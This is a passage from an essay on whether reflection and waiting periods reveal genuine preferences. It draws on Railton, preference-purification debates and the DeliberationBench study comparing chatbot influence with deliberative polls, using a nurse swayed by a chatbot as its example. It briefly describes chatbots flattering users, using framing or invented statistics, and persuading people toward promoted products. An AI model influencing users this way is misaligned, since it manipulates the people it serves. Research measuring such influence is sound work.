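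Much of what Colin wants is a means to something else, such as sleeping at night. If he clearly pictured finishing the course and finding no job, he might lose interest in it. But he may also want to be admired for his intelligence, and no fact about the job market contradicts that. Brandt was mainly concerned with this second kind of desire, for things people want for their own sake.

Brandt accepted that a desire counts as rational if someone learned it so firmly in childhood that no information can shift it. Sennett objects that an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family and job would then be rational too. Sennett considers, as one alternative, calling a desire rational only if information would create or strengthen it, and putting desires that information leaves untouched in a separate category. The difference matters for Colin, whose wish could survive 30 days of thought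 either because the facts support it or because they don't affect it.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines giving a person, A, complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, a perfect imagination and flawless reasoning about how to reach his goals. Railton calls this improved version of the person A+. In Railton's view, what is good for A is roughly what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to take A's place. What A+ wants for himself is a poor guide to what is good for A. For example, A+ already has complete knowledge and so doesn't want more information, but A may badly need some.

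In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Tad, another traveller in the same state, wants clear fluids, drinks them and recovers, while Lonnie stays listless.

Colin-Plus would know how much Colin would miss his patients and how well he would cope with a desk job. Colin would learn very little of this from a 30-day wait. If acting on the right desires tends to make people feel better, as it did for Tad, Colin would learn more from a month's trial as an analyst than from waiting.

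### There may be no settled preference underneath

Economists also try to correct for the effects of ignorance and poor reasoning on people's preferences. When someone's choices are inconsistent, many economists treat the inconsistency as a mistake and try to work out what the person would have chosen without it. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this method treats each human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and doesn't explain how such an agent could form preferences.

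They describe an experiment in which students put a value on a coffee mug. Those who owned the mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while those choosing between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. There is no good reason for such a large difference, but that doesn't make either figure the correct one. In another experiment, workers choosing snacks for delivery a week later were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them would have been hungrier. Colin's answer could likewise depend on whether his 30 days end after a holiday or after a run of night shifts.

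Defenders of purification might reply that a perfect reasoner would not be so easily swayed. Infante and colleagues test this with an imaginary man, SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. Otherwise he is just like Joe, an ordinary person who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he breaks no rule of sound reasoning by taking whichever is in front.

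Colin's choice could be like this. One career offers close contact with patients and the other offers evenings at home, and complete knowledge of both might not make either one the better choice. A chatbot that kept mentioning data analysis would then have swayed his decision without causing any error that reflection could correct.

The critique allows some corrections. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake if it buys energy from one supplier when another sells exactly the same energy for less. Colin can also be wrong about his chances of finding a job, and correcting him doesn't require a theory of his true self.

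*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by separating two kinds of rationality. Roughly, procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, and structural rationality concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural view, purifying Colin's preferences means making them coherent, which doesn't require imagining a flawless reasoner inside him. This answers the complaint about the inner agent, but people can often make their preferences coherent in more than one way. Colin could give less weight to his evenings and stay, or give less weight to his patients and leave.

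Some of the disagreement may also be narrower than it looks. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had discussed the philosopher Daniel Hausman's defence of purification at length. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), their reply to him, they acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they were criticising. Hausman also accepts that sound reasoning may fail to rank some pairs of options.

### Reflection can create a preference

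Trying to discover a preference can change it. Railton notes that merely reflecting on what we want tends to affect what we then say we want. He treats this as a measurement problem, not as a reason to doubt that people have real interests.

The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped develop the standard theory of rational choice, considered two choices between gambles. The first was between $500,000 for certain (Gamble 1) and a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing (Gamble 2). The second was between an 11 percent chance of $500,000 (Gamble 3) and a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million (Gamble 4). Like many people, he preferred Gambles 1 and 4. He then rewrote all four gambles as prizes for the same 100 lottery tickets.

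| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | Nothing | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2.5 million | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

In each choice, both gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so those tickets make no difference. On the other 11 tickets, the two choices are identical. Savage's theory therefore requires him to prefer either Gambles 1 and 3 or Gambles 2 and 4, but it doesn't determine which pair. He resolved the conflict by switching from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He could have switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 instead, so his final preferences were at least partly a product of the exercise.

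Something similar may happen if the hospital asks Colin to write down his reasons for leaving. To produce a consistent account, he might play down how much he enjoys his patients, and then come to believe what he wrote.

A preference that someone forms by reflecting still has value. Colin may have first decided to become a ward manager when an interviewer asked where he saw himself in five years. If people often make up their minds this way, it becomes less important to find out what they wanted all along and more important to ask whether they decided under fair conditions.

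### The person who reflects has already changed

Another weakness of the 30-day pause is that the Colin of July does the reflecting. Full information would correct his false beliefs, but it might not remove his new taste for being told he is clever. If Railton's procedure began with the Colin of January, it could produce a different Colin-Plus with different advice. Railton defines a person's good at a particular time and sets aside the questions that arise when interests change.

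The order in which people learn things might matter too. Railton suggests we could work out what A+ would want by correcting A's beliefs a few at a time, but only if the order doesn't affect the result, which he calls "a big if". A chatbot largely controls that order. If it described the worst of nursing first, Colin may have taken everything he later heard about hospitals as further reason to leave.

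A record of earlier preferences would help. In January, Colin could have written down what he wanted from work, why he wanted to manage a ward, and what would change his mind. In July he could go through his new reasons one by one. He can confirm that the hours are regular, but only the chatbot has said that he has an exceptional mind for numbers. Without the record, he might not remember that he used to care about running a ward.

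But because people like to be consistent, a written record can also hold Colin to an ambition he would otherwise have outgrown. The January plan had its own influences, perhaps a parent or a manager he admired, and Colin made it when he knew very little about other careers. If the old plan always took precedence over the new one, nothing he learned from a chatbot could change his goals.

The record works better as a source of questions. Colin should still be free to decide that he was wrong when he wrote it. He should also keep it where the chatbot can't read it, because a list of what would change his mind would help anyone trying to change it.

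Even a perfect record would show only that Colin had changed. People switch careers without help from AI, and many are right to. To judge the chatbot's role, researchers would need to compare its influence with that of a process most people consider fair.

### How a deliberative poll works

Deliberative polling is one candidate. The political scientist James Fishkin developed it in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it properly. Organisers have since held more than 150 such polls in 50 countries. They typically run as follows:

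1. Organisers recruit a random, representative sample of citizens and ask them to rate a set of policy proposals, from 0 for strong opposition to 10 for strong support.
2. Participants read briefing materials that experts have checked for balance.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups with people who may disagree with them.
4. They put questions to a panel of competing experts.
5. They rate the same proposals again.

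In deliberative polls, average opinions often change substantially, and participants tend to know more about the subject afterwards. On complex policy questions, the views of opposing parties' supporters can also move closer together.

Participants can only rate the proposals that the organisers give them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out this limit and a broader objection from sociologists, that public opinion is partly a product of the questions pollsters choose to ask. As in the cafeteria argument, a group may have no settled opinion until someone frames the choice.

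### Scoring chatbots against the polls

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use these polls as a standard for AI influence. They reason that people with different politics will never agree on which way a chatbot should move opinion, but might agree on what a fair process looks like. Their core claim, from an essay about the project (*AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*), is that an AI should influence a user's views in much the same way as taking part in a deliberative poll on the same topic would. They assume that opinions in these polls change mainly because of new information, reflection and discussion.

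The benchmark uses 65 proposals from four American polls from 2019 to 2023, which had 2,460 participants in total. More than half of the proposals concern how chatbots should behave, and the rest cover taxes, benefits, energy and voting.

They then ran an experiment with 4,088 Americans and six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Each person rated the proposals on one topic, talked with one of the models and then rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and a control group discussed travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone, and they invited participants to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

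For each proposal *j*, the comparison uses two numbers:

A*ⱼ* = average rating after the AI conversation − average rating before it

D*ⱼ* = average rating after the deliberative poll − average rating before it

A and D have a positive correlation across the proposals if those that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues found a positive association for both the chatbot proposals (*p* = 0.01) and the other policy proposals (*p* = 0.02). They found none in the control group, so chatting with an AI does not by itself explain the result.

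An AI's effects on opinion can correlate perfectly with a poll's even when they differ in size and direction. For example, if a poll changed support for three hypothetical proposals by +1, 0 and −1 points, and an AI changed it by +0.3, +0.2 and +0.1, the correlation would be perfect. Yet the AI's effect on the first proposal would be less than a third of the poll's, and its effect on the last would be in the opposite direction. A useful report on a model would therefore also list the proposals on which the two effects differed.

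The six models had similar effects. They differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, and chance alone would produce at least one such difference about 11 percent of the time. Kroner Dale and colleagues find this encouraging, but only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences. Participants did rate the conversations differently, with DeepSeek's model scoring well and GPT-5 poorly, which suggests that how much people enjoy talking to a chatbot is a poor guide to how it affects their views.

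The chatbots differed from the polls in one important respect, which was how far apart people's opinions ended up.

| Change on the 0 to 10 scale | Deliberative polls | AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation) | Fell by 0.13 | Rose by 0.10 on chatbot proposals and 0.11 on the others |
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | Fell by 0.31 | Rose by 0.03, which could be chance |

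The rise in the spread of opinion was not clearly different from the change in the control group (*p* = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it. But there was no sign that the conversations brought opinions closer together, as the polls had. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, but didn't test this. A simpler possible explanation is that people talking privately with a chatbot don't have to answer another person who disagrees.

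### Whether resemblance makes influence legitimate

Hewitt and colleagues take the association as a sign that the models' influence is broadly desirable. That is a lot to infer from average changes in opinion. An average can rise by half a point because everyone moved up by half a point, or because half the group moved up by two points and the other half moved down by one. In the second case, the chatbot could be flattering each person's existing view and still match the poll's average change.

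A chatbot could also reach the same result by bad means. Suppose a poll increases support for nuclear power because participants question engineers and safety experts, and a chatbot increases it by the same amount with invented statistics. The two would get the same result on the benchmark. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments, and want companies to test accuracy and balance separately.

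Good influence can also fail the test. If new evidence has appeared since a poll, a well-informed chatbot should move people differently. The researchers left out immigration and other issues because the relevant facts had changed too much within a few years. They recommend examining each large disagreement individually, and they consider a disagreement especially worrying if it benefits the company that made the model. This could happen here, because some of the proposals concern what chatbots may do with users' past conversations.

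The polls themselves are open to question. Whoever chooses the briefing materials may sway the participants. The fall in disagreement could come from good arguments or from people in small groups shifting towards their neighbours out of politeness. People in another random sample might have changed their minds differently. All the data came from the United States, so the results may not apply to people elsewhere, who may also have different ideas about what makes influence acceptable.

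For these reasons, Kroner Dale and colleagues don't want developers to train models to score well on the benchmark, and they don't regard a perfect correlation as ideal. They see a correlation near zero, or especially a negative one, as a cause for concern. The benchmark is more defensible as a warning sign than as a training target, since a low correlation can be a useful warning even though a high one doesn't prove that a model is safe.

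Colin can't use the benchmark to decide whether to leave nursing. No representative sample has debated his career, and if one had, its average opinion would not bind him. The experiment also measured opinions right after one short conversation, whereas Colin's goals changed over six months.

Colin could still borrow the procedure. Before resigning, he could read the best case for each career, talk to a nurse who stayed and one who left, and ask a recent graduate of the course about finding work. He could rate both careers before and after. This would give him information and disagreement during his 30 days, which a waiting period alone would not. Researchers could test the procedure by offering it to a random half of a group of people considering a new career, then asking everyone two years later how they feel about their decision.

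### Required steps and chosen steps

A hospital that required all this of every nurse who wanted to resign would be paternalistic, since it would be interfering with their choices for their own good. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argue that some paternalism is unavoidable. In their example, which Infante and colleagues discuss, a cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, and its choice affects what people eat. The director might as well choose an arrangement that makes customers better off "as judged by themselves". By the same reasoning, a required pause would not disturb a neutral choice, because the chatbot had already arranged Colin's options.

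But if Colin has no settled preference between the two careers, the hospital can't claim to be serving his own judgement. Its managers would be relying on their own idea of a good career, and they have an interest in keeping nurses. Thoma (2020) calls the critique by Infante and colleagues powerful and asks how economists can still avoid paternalism when people choose differently in different contexts. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* describes two ways to decide which preferences count. One assumes these preferences don't depend on context, and the other relies on consumer sovereignty, roughly letting people judge for themselves. A rule-maker who takes the second approach has little basis for overruling Colin in July.

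How a required step works also matters. Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch, quoted by Infante and colleagues, distinguish rational persuasion from "shaping", using flaws in people's decision-making to get them to choose one option. Showing Colin the course's employment figures is rational persuasion. Cancelling his resignation unless he confirms it a month later is closer to shaping, because it relies partly on him forgetting. Even a plain delay can favour one side. In bargaining experiments, it made people more willing to accept low offers.

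The objection is much weaker when people choose the friction themselves. In January, Colin might have known he was prone to sudden enthusiasms and wished he weren't. That wish is a second-order desire in Frankfurt's sense, and a 30-day rule he set for himself would help him act on it.

Self-chosen friction has its own problem, since a rule Colin sets in January would restrict him in July, when he may be wiser. He can reduce this problem by having the rule require him to reconsider a change instead of forbidding it, and by giving the rule an expiry date. As with Ruth's delay on large contracts, the rule would have to be slow to remove, and it would not protect people who don't expect to be persuaded.

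The case for a required step is therefore strongest when the choice could be a mistake by anyone's idea of a good life. It is reasonable to require a lender or training company to show the total price and the share of graduates who find work, and then wait a few days before taking £9,000. The wait does little harm to someone who has chosen well, and the company has an obvious reason to hurry people. If Colin is changing his ambition, which might be the best decision he ever makes, it is better to offer him a pause and let him set its terms.

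### What surviving a pause shows

When Colin still wants to leave after 30 days, he and his hospital learn that his wish was more than a passing mood, which is worth knowing before he gives up a secure job. But the wish would probably also have lasted if it had been based on flattery or on a false claim he had no reason to check.

The e-book experiment gives an idea of how little survival can reveal about a preference's origins. Of the people who first kept their book, 84 percent of those who had talked with a persuasive chatbot kept it again after learning about the promotion, compared with 92 percent of those who had used a search page. Suppose someone is equally likely to come from either group. Once we know that they kept the book a second time, the chance that they had used the search page is

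0.92 ÷ (0.92 + 0.84) = 0.52

Their second decision raises the probability only from 50 to 52 percent. These people had learned which books the researchers were promoting, whereas Colin has only had time to think. To judge whether his new ambition arose fairly, someone would have to read six months of conversations, check the claims in them and find out what instructions the company had given the chatbot.
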